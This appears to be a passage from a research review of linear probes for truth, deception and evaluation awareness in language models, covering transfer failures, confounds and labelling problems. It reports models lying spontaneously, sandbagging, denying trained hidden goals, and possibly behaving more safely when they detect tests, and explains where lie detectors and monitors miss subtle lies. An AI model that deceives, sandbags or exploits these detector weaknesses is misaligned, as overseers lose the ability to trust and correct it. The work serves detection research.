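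In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a science question from MMLU. It then receives the question again, along with a biography of an expert user who prefers a certain answer. In the lying examples, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the honest examples, the user prefers the model's first answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lying examples from the honest ones by detecting agreement.

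In one version of this dataset, Ying and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had initially answered correctly. This makes the sycophantic answers false and the honest ones true, so a truth probe should work, but the results hardly changed. However, the questions are harder than the training statements, and the model's answers differ only in a letter, as in "I believe the best answer is (D)". An AUROC of 0.55 could come from the difficulty, the format or the sycophancy. Testing the same probes on the same questions without a user's opinion would help separate these explanations.

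Difficulty and format seem to be only part of the reason, judging by a comparison with base models, which have not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. With stronger regularisation, probes trained on four of the truth types reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Ying and colleagues think post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood. In the Qwen models they tested, this difference appeared only with the stronger regularisation.

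In the expectation-inverted lying dataset, described earlier, the prompt asks for dishonesty and true statements count as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 on it, and one that tracked obedience to the prompt would score close to 1. The truth probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. The instruction apparently disrupted what the probes measure, even though the statements were ordinary facts.

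In the opposite direction, reversing the probe's sign would change the AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72. The probe therefore responds to truth, but less strongly than one trained on another truth type.

### Do "orthogonal" and "spectrum" conflict?

Ying and colleagues argue that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work on all datasets to those that work on only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. Azizian and colleagues conclude instead that models have several geometries of truth that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

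The argument for orthogonality rests partly on the angles between probe weights. Azizian and colleagues call two probes nearly orthogonal if their cosine is below 0.5, which allows angles as small as 60 degrees. Their activations have 3,584 dimensions, where the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of only 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 would meet their definition while being far above chance. They also found that plain cosines correlated only moderately with transfer (r = 0.59). In Ying and colleagues' data, the plain cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer AUROC, and the weighted cosine from the mathematics section explained 98%.

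Ying and colleagues' own procedure shows that the angle between probes' weights can mean little. They trained a probe on all datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had five directions. These directions are at right angles to each other by construction, yet each separated true from false with high accuracy across the datasets.

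Activation patterns are a better test because they don't include the weights a probe uses to cancel noise. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared differences of means for three question sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers include popular misconceptions. They labelled answers supplied by the datasets, not the models' own answers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the cosines between the three directions all ranged from −0.15 to 0.15. In Gemma-2-2B, the directions partly aligned.

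Armstrong and colleagues estimated each direction from 50 questions, so noise must account for some of the low cosines between tasks. The reliability of a direction estimated from N questions in D dimensions is roughly 1 − D/(N·R²), where R is the length of the average difference divided by its typical standard deviation per dimension. For ARC-Challenge, they report an R of 9.0 for the Qwen model, which has 1,536 dimensions, and 8.1 for the Llama model, which has 2,048. Directions estimated from two separate samples of 50 ARC questions would therefore have a cosine of at most about 0.6 in Qwen and 0.4 in Llama. The cosines between tasks are well below these limits, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least in these two small models.

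The ARC direction also worked on related MMLU subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models encode factual correctness separately from "calibrated truthfulness". A simpler explanation is that the ARC direction tracks what people commonly say. Such a direction would work on science exam questions but fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit popular mistakes.

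One probe can work on different tasks even if their patterns are nearly orthogonal. Suppose seven tasks each have a pattern g + sᵢ, where g is common to all tasks and sᵢ belongs to task i. Suppose also that all these parts are orthogonal to each other, the noise is equal in every direction, and the best probe in each task has an m of 5 (an AUROC above 0.999). The table compares a case where g has length 1 and each sᵢ has length 2 with one where there is no common part.

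| Probe trained on | AUROC with a common part | AUROC with no common part |
|---|---|---|
| One other task | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| The six other tasks | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| All seven tasks | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Joint training gives a good probe even without a common part, as in the earlier example with role vectors. The six-task probe is more informative because it is tested on a task it was not trained on. If there is a common part, adding training tasks brings the probe closer to g, and with 40 other tasks it would reach 0.93. Otherwise, adding tasks doesn't help.

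The two groups' findings are largely compatible. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, too, a probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than probes trained on each dataset separately. Adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well as joint training. They took this as a sign that the probes' directions were orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But directions that point roughly the same way reinforce each other when added.

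The high transfer between truth types is good evidence that they have a part in common, at least for short statements. Liu and colleagues also found in 2024 that training on more than 40 datasets made truth probes transfer much better, which fits the left column of the table. The evidence is weaker for the correctness of a model's own answers, since six training datasets were not enough to make probes transfer well.

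It is also uncertain whether directions specific to one dataset track truth. To find such directions, Ying and colleagues removed the general directions and then trained new probes. Each new probe was accurate on the dataset it was trained on and mostly near chance on the others. A confound found only in that dataset, such as the way its false claims were worded, would produce the same result.

### More computing steps and different instructions

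Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied how much a model has to work out. Their factual tasks all concern the locations of cities. The simplest task uses statements of a single fact. Harder ones add a negation, join two facts, or require the model to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Three arithmetic tasks use equations with one, two or three operations. The figures below come from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

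Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated and joined facts but poorly to counting over five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities was almost perfect on that task but reached an AUROC of only 0.57 over five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five. By the transfer ratio that Xu used for brain scans, applied here to AUROC, only 22% of the above-chance performance transferred (0.07/0.32). When probes were trained and tested on the same task, performance dropped at three cities and changed little with a fourth or fifth. With two cities, the model can check each one separately instead of counting, which may explain why the probe results for that task resemble those for joined facts.

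Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two and worse still on those with three. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in activations for single facts, but only 1.1% for counting over five cities and 0.5% for equations with three operations.

Poulis and colleagues concede that statement length could explain some of this, since harder statements are also longer. They also did not examine the model's answers. If the model can't count the cities correctly, its activations may not encode whether a statement is true. That could explain why the five-city probe reached only 0.82, but not why the two-city probe did so much worse.

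Adding instructions to a prompt can change the direction a probe finds, even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For single, negated and joined facts, the probe weights from the two formats were almost orthogonal. Instructions also improved transfer to these facts, from 0.96 to perfect for probes trained on equations with one operation, and from weak to 0.96 for probes trained on equations with two.

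This improvement may arise because a probe at "Answer:" reads the answer the model is about to output, rather than because the model represents truth more consistently. Two controls fit this explanation. The direction stayed close to the one for bare statements when the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:". The gain in transfer disappeared when they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence". The exact answer word matters less, because prompts for "True" or "False" gave similar directions to prompts for "Yes" or "No".

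A researcher could test whether a probe tracks truth or a planned answer by asking whether the statement is incorrect instead of correct. The probe's reading should stay the same if it tracks truth and flip if it tracks the planned answer.

### Reworded statements and changed definitions

A transfer test can also fail because the information is weaker in the target task. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by training new probes on statements that they had altered by adding typing errors, negating them, rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then measured how improbable each set of statements was to the model, as a sign of how little the statements resembled the training data.

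On the original true and false statements, probes in Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as alterations made the text less familiar, and this happened across four model families. The decline was steepest on MMLU, and it remained when the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Because they trained each probe on the altered text, a shift in the probe's direction or threshold can't explain the decline. The model's own judgement of whether a statement was true also got worse, so the decline is unlikely to come from the probes alone. Some of the alterations may have damaged the meaning, though, since a typing error in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the sentence.

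The definition of truth can also change. Ying and colleagues counted accurate statements about fiction as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put them in a third category, neither true nor false, together with statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved either the fictional or the invented statements into the "true" group, trained the probe again, and measured the retraction rate:

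retraction rate = true statements the probe no longer accepts / true statements it accepted before

A parallel test placed 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt before a question about an ordinary fact. Across 21 models, invented statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones, and the rate in the prompting test was often above 50%.

Dies and colleagues describe both tests as measures of how stable a model's beliefs are. That is reasonable for the prompting test, because the prompts change what the model reads and how it answers. In the probing test, the model processes the same statements before and after the relabelling, so its activations are identical. A retraction in this test shows only that the probe's boundary depends on which statements the researcher labelled true.

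## Transfer tests of deception probes

A model can mislead without saying anything false, and it can say something false by mistake. To detect deception, researchers therefore often use a localizer task that varies the model's instructions instead of the truth of a statement.

### One sentence under two instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual way to train a deception probe. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and writes a sentence into its reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The researcher then repeats this with the same sentence, but tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. Next, the researcher trains a logistic regression on the activations at the reply's tokens to predict which instruction the model was given. The researcher leaves out the last five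 tokens so that the probe can't use the words that make the sentence true or false.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced these instruction-pair probes in 2025. They trained the probes on simple facts and tested them on scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the AUROC was above 0.96 on such datasets, but that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

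False alarms like these are expected given the training data. The examples are labeled by instruction, so an intention to deceive always occurs together with the word "deceptive" and with playing a dishonest character. The data therefore can't show which of the three the probe has learned, as in the famous-places example when fame and truth always match.

The same method did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets, with 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie and 0.518 on sandbagging. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This suggests that the activations separate honest from deceptive responses, although such probes can also rely on quirks of that dataset.

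The lowest score, 0.374, came from questions in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe classifies honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

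### Lies that nobody asked for

A deployed model that deceives its users will usually do so without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares deception with and without instructions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about the fact. For instructed deception, the prompt told the model to deceive by fabricating or omitting something, while for spontaneous deception it only gave the model a reason to lie. In one scenario, a factory's incident report records that a guard failure injured a worker, and disclosing this would bring heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another language model judged which of the spontaneous answers were deceptive.

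The table gives results at layer 35, with every probe tested on the response tokens. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, at the last token of the prompt | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

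Probes transferred almost perfectly from spontaneous to instructed lies, but less well in the other direction. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe trained on them has to find features that generalise. The instruction itself could also explain the asymmetry, because a probe trained on instructed lies can rely on the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous scenarios. Dijkstra and colleagues proposed a similar reason why their classifiers transferred better from imagining to seeing than the reverse.

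The probe in the last row was trained only on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It still ranked spontaneous lies well, so the activations that follow an instruction to deceive must have something in common with those during an unprompted lie. But 0.918 is probably too high, because it is the best result across several layers and token positions. With one random seed, balanced accuracy was 50% at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30 and 87% at layer 35.

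Transfer was worse when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. Trained on instructed examples, it recognised 99.5% of honest spontaneous answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A shifted threshold could produce this pattern, and without an AUROC for this test we can't tell whether the probe still ranked the answers correctly. The asymmetry was reversed in steering, where directions from instructed lies generally had the stronger effect.

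### How pooling hides a failed transfer

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to decide which of a model's responses an expensive, careful labeller should check during training. In its main dataset, DolusChat, the system prompt contains sensitive facts and the user asks a question that touches on them. To collect lies in a model's own words, the researchers often added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response," though the model sometimes deceived the user without one.

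The detector's AUROC on these responses was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 lies in the test set were spontaneous, and only 122 of the larger model's 2,928. At its working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's, or two or three out of 122.

The pooled AUROC could hardly have revealed this. It compares a random lie with a random truthful response, so it is a weighted average of the scores for the two kinds of lie:

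pooled AUROC = s·A₁ + (1 − s)·A₂

where s is the share of lies that are spontaneous, A₁ is the AUROC for spontaneous lies and A₂ is the AUROC for instructed ones. A detector that is perfect on instructed lies and at chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.95 for the smaller model (s = 0.09) and 0.98 for the larger one (s = 0.04). The reported scores are no higher than this. If half the lies were spontaneous, the same detector would score 0.75, and if all of them were, it would score 0.5.

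Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues also compared each spontaneous lie with a truthful response to the same prompt. Detectors trained on the models' own responses gave the lie the higher score in 61% of pairs for the smaller model and 72% for the larger. Detectors trained on responses by other writers did so in 54% and 53% of pairs. For instructed lies, the figures ranged from 90% to 100%.

They don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it misses are subtle. Some rely on omissions, euphemisms or invented details, and a few reveal the damaging fact nearly as clearly as an honest answer would. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system about the safety of donated shipments, some of which had contained hidden explosives. The response labelled deceptive discloses the explosives in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the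 detector gives both a score of 0.09.

This reading could reconcile the result with Luikham's, because Luikham kept only clear cases among the spontaneous answers and dropped those that mixed types of deception equally. But the two studies also used different scenarios, layers and tokens. Separating the effect of subtlety from that of lacking an instruction would require comparing subtle and blatant lies, both instructed and spontaneous. It would also require controlling for writing style, since some of the instructed lies contain stage directions such as "(nervously chuckling)".

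### Failures on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models across seven datasets. The datasets include insider trading, a game of persuasion, instructed deception and models fine-tuned to keep a secret. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

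With the threshold set to flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests, the benchmark's instruction-pair probe performed near chance on most datasets. In the hardest dataset, models are asked whether they know the answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and they deny knowledge they had shown elsewhere. Neither the instruction-pair probe nor a probe that reads a prefilled "No" to the question "Was your last response deceptive?" detected these lies. A language model that judges the transcript was the best detector overall, but it also failed here, because the truth of "I do not know" depends on what the tested model knows. Only a probe trained on the benchmark detected these lies.

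The instruction-pair probe's failure depends partly on which layer's activations it uses. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe of this type ranked the knowledge lies mostly backwards at layer 20 (AUROC 0.11) and mostly correctly at layer 40 (0.94). But at layer 40 it still caught none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. The 0.94 is also weak evidence that the probe detects lying, because checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.92 without any activations.

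Probes trained on other kinds of lie also did worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on each of six datasets, five from the benchmark and one of instruction pairs. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance.

### Matching the probe to the lie

One explanation for these failures is that there is no single feature of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes while varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, not particular content. But the wording of the prompt and the role it assigns also change with the instruction pair, so probes that respond to the wording or the role would give the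 same result.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including concealment, bluffing and dishonesty under pressure. The best resulting probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. This gain is inflated because they chose each probe by its score on the same test data. A single probe chosen with separate examples averaged 0.721.

Other checks suggest that part of the larger gain is real. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On newly generated examples of each type, the matching probe beat the default one for 12 of the 16 types and was among the best three for 8. But the types don't correspond to 16 separate features. Probes for six of them, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave highly correlated scores (0.84 to 0.97).

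This remedy requires knowing in advance how a model will deceive. Even the best-matched probes scored only 0.657 on sandbagging and 0.697 on the MASK questions where the default probe had scored 0.374.

### Selecting components that transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) proposes that a probe fails because it puts weight on the wrong parts of the activations. The paper divides the training activations into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A probe trained on all the components can put large weights on those that encode surface features of the training texts. Removing those components before training forces the probe to use the others.

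In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes that used a small subset of components performed almost as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Finding the right subset without labels from the target task is harder. One method was to have a language model examine the texts that activated each component most and least, and judge whether they suggested a form of deception that would transfer.

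Using the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible result on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. If the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.60 and the best possible result were 0.90, the AUROC would rise to 0.83 for insider trading and 0.68 for sandbagging. Reducing the number of components is not enough by itself to improve transfer. When Al Zami and colleagues restricted probes to three components derived from role-play, the average transfer AUROC fell from 0.732 to 0.639.

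### Separate directions for personas and knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid fitting a probe to any particular set of lies. They had each model answer questions in deceptive and honest roles and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one to get what they call a persona direction.

A persona direction can't easily detect a false "I do not know", since the same words may be honest. The researchers therefore built a second direction from 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about private details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They tested this knowledge direction on lies and honest denials with the same wording.

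The table compares the four models at their middle layer, except for the benchmark's instruction-pair probe, which uses an earlier layer. The last column gives, in brackets, the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded on the same responses. A random direction scores 0.5 on average, but many score much higher on a small set of correlated activations.

| Model | Instruction-pair probe, all lies | Persona direction, all lies | Knowledge direction, same wording |
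|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.682 | 0.899 | 0.793 (0.733) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.530 | 0.441 | 0.602 (0.584) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.570 | 0.762 | 0.840 (0.755) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.527 | 0.900 | 0.585 (0.622) |

The persona direction did much better than the benchmark's probe on every model except Qwen. Some of this gain came from the change of layer. An instruction-pair probe at the same layer as the persona direction reached 0.778 on Llama and matched it on Mistral. The knowledge direction beat the random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

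The persona direction is probably not specific to deception. On Llama, with the knowledge lies excluded, a direction from sycophantic and non-sycophantic roles transferred slightly better than it did (0.936 against 0.917), although none of those roles was deceptive. On the knowledge lies, persona directions mostly followed the wording of the reply.

The researchers built their main detector by adding the two directions. On Llama, it did no better on average than the persona direction alone. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses in each dataset, it caught 38% of Llama's lies, while the persona direction caught 47%. On eight datasets from an outside competition, the combined detector averaged 0.657, compared with 0.784 for an ordinary instruction-pair probe.

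### Broader training data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that detectors trained on unrelated datasets raised many false alarms on the DolusChat dataset. A detector trained on MASK and set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful responses in Qwen models. A detector trained on DolusChat itself flagged fewer than 3% of them for all but the smallest models. They concluded that the training data must cover the kinds of text the detector will run on.

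Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To avoid the question of intent, they labelled only statements that contradict a fact given earlier in the transcript. Many examples start with a true or false answer and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the final reply, "Yes" or "No", is true. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie, so if all four combinations are equally common, neither the earlier answer nor the final word alone predicts the label. The label is then the product of two features, just as the colour of a disc in Othello depends on whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. A linear probe can read the label only if the model has combined the two features.

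The researchers tested their probes on software agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. Performance kept rising as the training data grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples. The kind of probe mattered for one large model, Kimi K3, where linear probes reached 0.89 and probes that combine many layers and tokens reached 0.98. On another set, which had longer scenarios, the researchers had to ask the agent a more specific question to limit false alarms.

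These agents were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that the probes transfer to spontaneous deception. A test on political questions comes closer to testing that. For all but the smallest of six models developed in China, probes distinguished false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excludes subtle lies like those the DolusChat detector missed.

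They also tested eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Cooney had found probes ineffective on such models. The new probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. Their median across the eight was 0.908, but a method without a probe had a slightly higher median of 0.913. In that method, researchers ask the model whether it told the truth and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial.

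### When the label may be wrong

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda pointed out in 2025 that deception depends on what a model believes and intends, which researchers can't observe directly. This problem affects all of these tests. A model that answers an arithmetic question wrongly during a safety evaluation may be sandbagging, or it may have made a mistake. If researchers label a mistake as deception and the probe doesn't flag it, they will count the probe's correct output as a failure to transfer.

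Mislabelled test data can make a good probe appear not to transfer. If a probe recognises every lie and never flags an honest response, but a share q of the responses labelled as lies are really honest, its measured AUROC will be 1 − q/2. It will score 0.85 if 30% of those labels are wrong, and 0.5, the same as chance, if all of them are. Wrong labels can also make a probe that detects only false statements seem to detect deception, if the test labels honest mistakes as lies.

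Wrong labels alone could explain the scores of 0.61 and 0.72 on spontaneous lies in DolusChat only if 78% and 56% of the supposed lies, respectively, were mislabelled. Such high rates can arise when lies are rare. Suppose a model lies in 5% of its responses, and a judge identifies all of these lies but also labels 5% of honest responses as lies. Almost half of the responses labelled as lies will then be honest. Instructed lies are less vulnerable to this error because most of the responses being judged are deceptive.

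Researchers can reduce the problem by checking how a model answers when it has no reason to lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, keeping only those that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer. The consistent answers are good evidence of what the model believed, but a different answer after the hint doesn't establish intent to deceive, since the hint may have changed that belief.

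Their probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on a model that had learned to underperform at mathematics and to deny doing so. They argue that the probe may be right, because the model may not believe in that context that it has the goal of underperforming. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But the increase could also have occurred because the denial then contradicts something in the transcript, which is the kind of falsehood the probe was trained to detect.

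In a similar case, the researchers trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role with free users, "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denials in that role are honest and the probe is right not to flag them. If the model represents itself as having the goal in both roles, the probe has failed to transfer between them. The probe's score alone can't show which explanation is correct.

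## Experiments that separate a concept from its usual cues

A probe can pass a transfer test because both datasets contain the same confound. Suppose a probe gives each text the score αz + βc, where z is +1 or −1 for the concept and c is +1 or −1 for a cue. If the cue matches the concept in both datasets, every text scores either α + β or −(α + β). The probe then classifies both datasets perfectly whether it tracks only the concept (β = 0), only the cue (α = 0) or both. Adding datasets doesn't distinguish these cases if the cue matches the concept in all of them.

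A crossed design adds the two missing combinations, the concept without the cue and the cue without the concept. In the famous-places example, where the score is 2z + 7.2c, changing only the truth of a sentence moves the score by 4, and changing only the fame of its place moves it by 14.4. The crossed design is the factorial design that Friston and colleagues wanted for brain imaging, with a cue instead of a task as the second factor.

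### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested rather than used normally. If a model behaves more safely in tests, the results will overstate how safe it is elsewhere. Researchers can ask a model whether a prompt looks like a test, but the question itself suggests that it is one. Probes avoid this problem, but they may detect the format of a test instead, because tests tend to have lettered options or tidy word problems, while real users write more loosely.

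Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the data for their preferred probe, a user asks whether the model knows that it is being evaluated, and the reply is yes or no. The probe is the difference between the average activations at the two answers. They built six such training sets, trained 80 probes on each (one per layer), and kept the probe from each set with the highest AUROC on a collection of testing and deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

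The preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on that collection, which is slightly too high because the same prompts were also used to choose the layer. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and random directions 0.517. The probe is therefore unlikely to detect only length or punctuation, but it could still be detecting format more broadly. The random directions are a weak control because they would average about 0.5 even if the two groups looked completely different.

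Noël (2026) points out in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that the testing prompts in this collection are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Surface form largely separates the two groups, and a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the scores in two later studies that used the collection. The errors of Nguyen and colleagues' probe also suggest that format matters. When a user asked for the three least common values in a list, the probe gave a test-like score, perhaps because the request resembles a benchmark problem.

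Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to existing safety tests. It classified all the insider-trading prompts and 94% of the sandbagging prompts as test-like. The researchers suggested that models may already recognise such tests as artificial, but the results would not support this if the probe mostly detects format.

### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the context of prompts (from a test or from a user) independently of their format (a benchmark's rigid layout or free text). Each of the four combinations had its own dataset, and three of these came from existing collections. For the fourth, Devbunova had a language model rewrite users' messages as benchmark questions without adding any mention of a test.

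The usual probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user messages. The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user message 113, so the probe could have relied on length to separate them. Devbunova therefore sampled user messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, leaving 1,076 of each. A second probe, the balanced probe, was trained on all four datasets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

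| Dataset | Context | Format | Usual probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' first messages to a chatbot | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

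Across the four datasets, the usual probe identified the format in 98% of cases and the context in 51%. The other layers gave nearly the same result. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, left the share classified as evaluation at about 0%, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. Some rewrites had accidentally included an answer, and removing those answers raised the share from 55–70% to about 94%.

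In brain imaging, the corresponding confound is a visual cue that accompanies the concept, such as a background that appears only behind faces. A face is visible without its background, but a model can only infer from cues in the prompt that it is being tested. If a user's question has four lettered options, a model could reasonably take it for an exam question. Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, so the 94.5% result shows that the probe responds to layout but not whether the model treats layout as a sign of a test.

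There is some evidence that models also rely on format when asked to classify prompts directly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had models judge Devbunova's prompts, and the best AUROC in 32 model runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both scored above 0.9 on benchmark-format prompts from tests and near zero on benchmark-format prompts from users, so they classified by format, much like the probe.

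The casual evaluation prompts have a more serious problem. They come from MuTual, which tests whether a model can reason about a dialogue, but Devbunova kept only the opening line, which she describes as an approximation. An opening line contains no task and probably nothing that indicates a test, so the usual probe may be correct in classifying 0% of these prompts as evaluations.

For the same reason, the balanced probe's 100% accuracy is hard to interpret as a sign of evaluation awareness. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual, whose lines are also shorter than the other prompts. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four datasets, so it could have scored 100% by recognising each source. If the average activations of the four sources don't lie in one plane, then however the sources are split into two pairs, some direction separates the averages of one pair from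 those of the other. A useful control would train a probe to separate benchmark questions and users' original messages from the other two datasets. If this meaningless grouping were just as easy to learn, the balanced probe's accuracy would be little evidence that it had detected context.

Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. A real user could have written many of these harmful requests, so this isn't clearly an error. But it shows that training on four datasets did not produce a probe that recognises tests in general.

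### Matched prompts and the choice of wording

Another approach removes the cue from the training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that match in task, style and length. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Because the prompts otherwise match, benchmark layout can't predict the label.

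They tested the resulting directions on 100 real user messages and 100 prompts from MASK, in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, and they report that a control with random directions supports the result. They argue that surface features of the datasets are unlikely to dominate a direction learned from matched pairs.

This is a good reply to Devbunova's criticism of how researchers train probes, but the test is still confounded because, as Heidari and colleagues concede, its prompts differ in topic, style and length. If the word "evaluator" shifts activations partly towards formal text, for example, the direction could rank MASK prompts correctly because they are more formal. The AUROC also fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron, when the researchers read the last token, it was about 0.8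 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards. Early layers have done little processing, so a high score there is more likely to reflect surface features. Applying the matched-pair directions to Devbunova's four datasets would be a better test, though the problem with the MuTual lines would remain.

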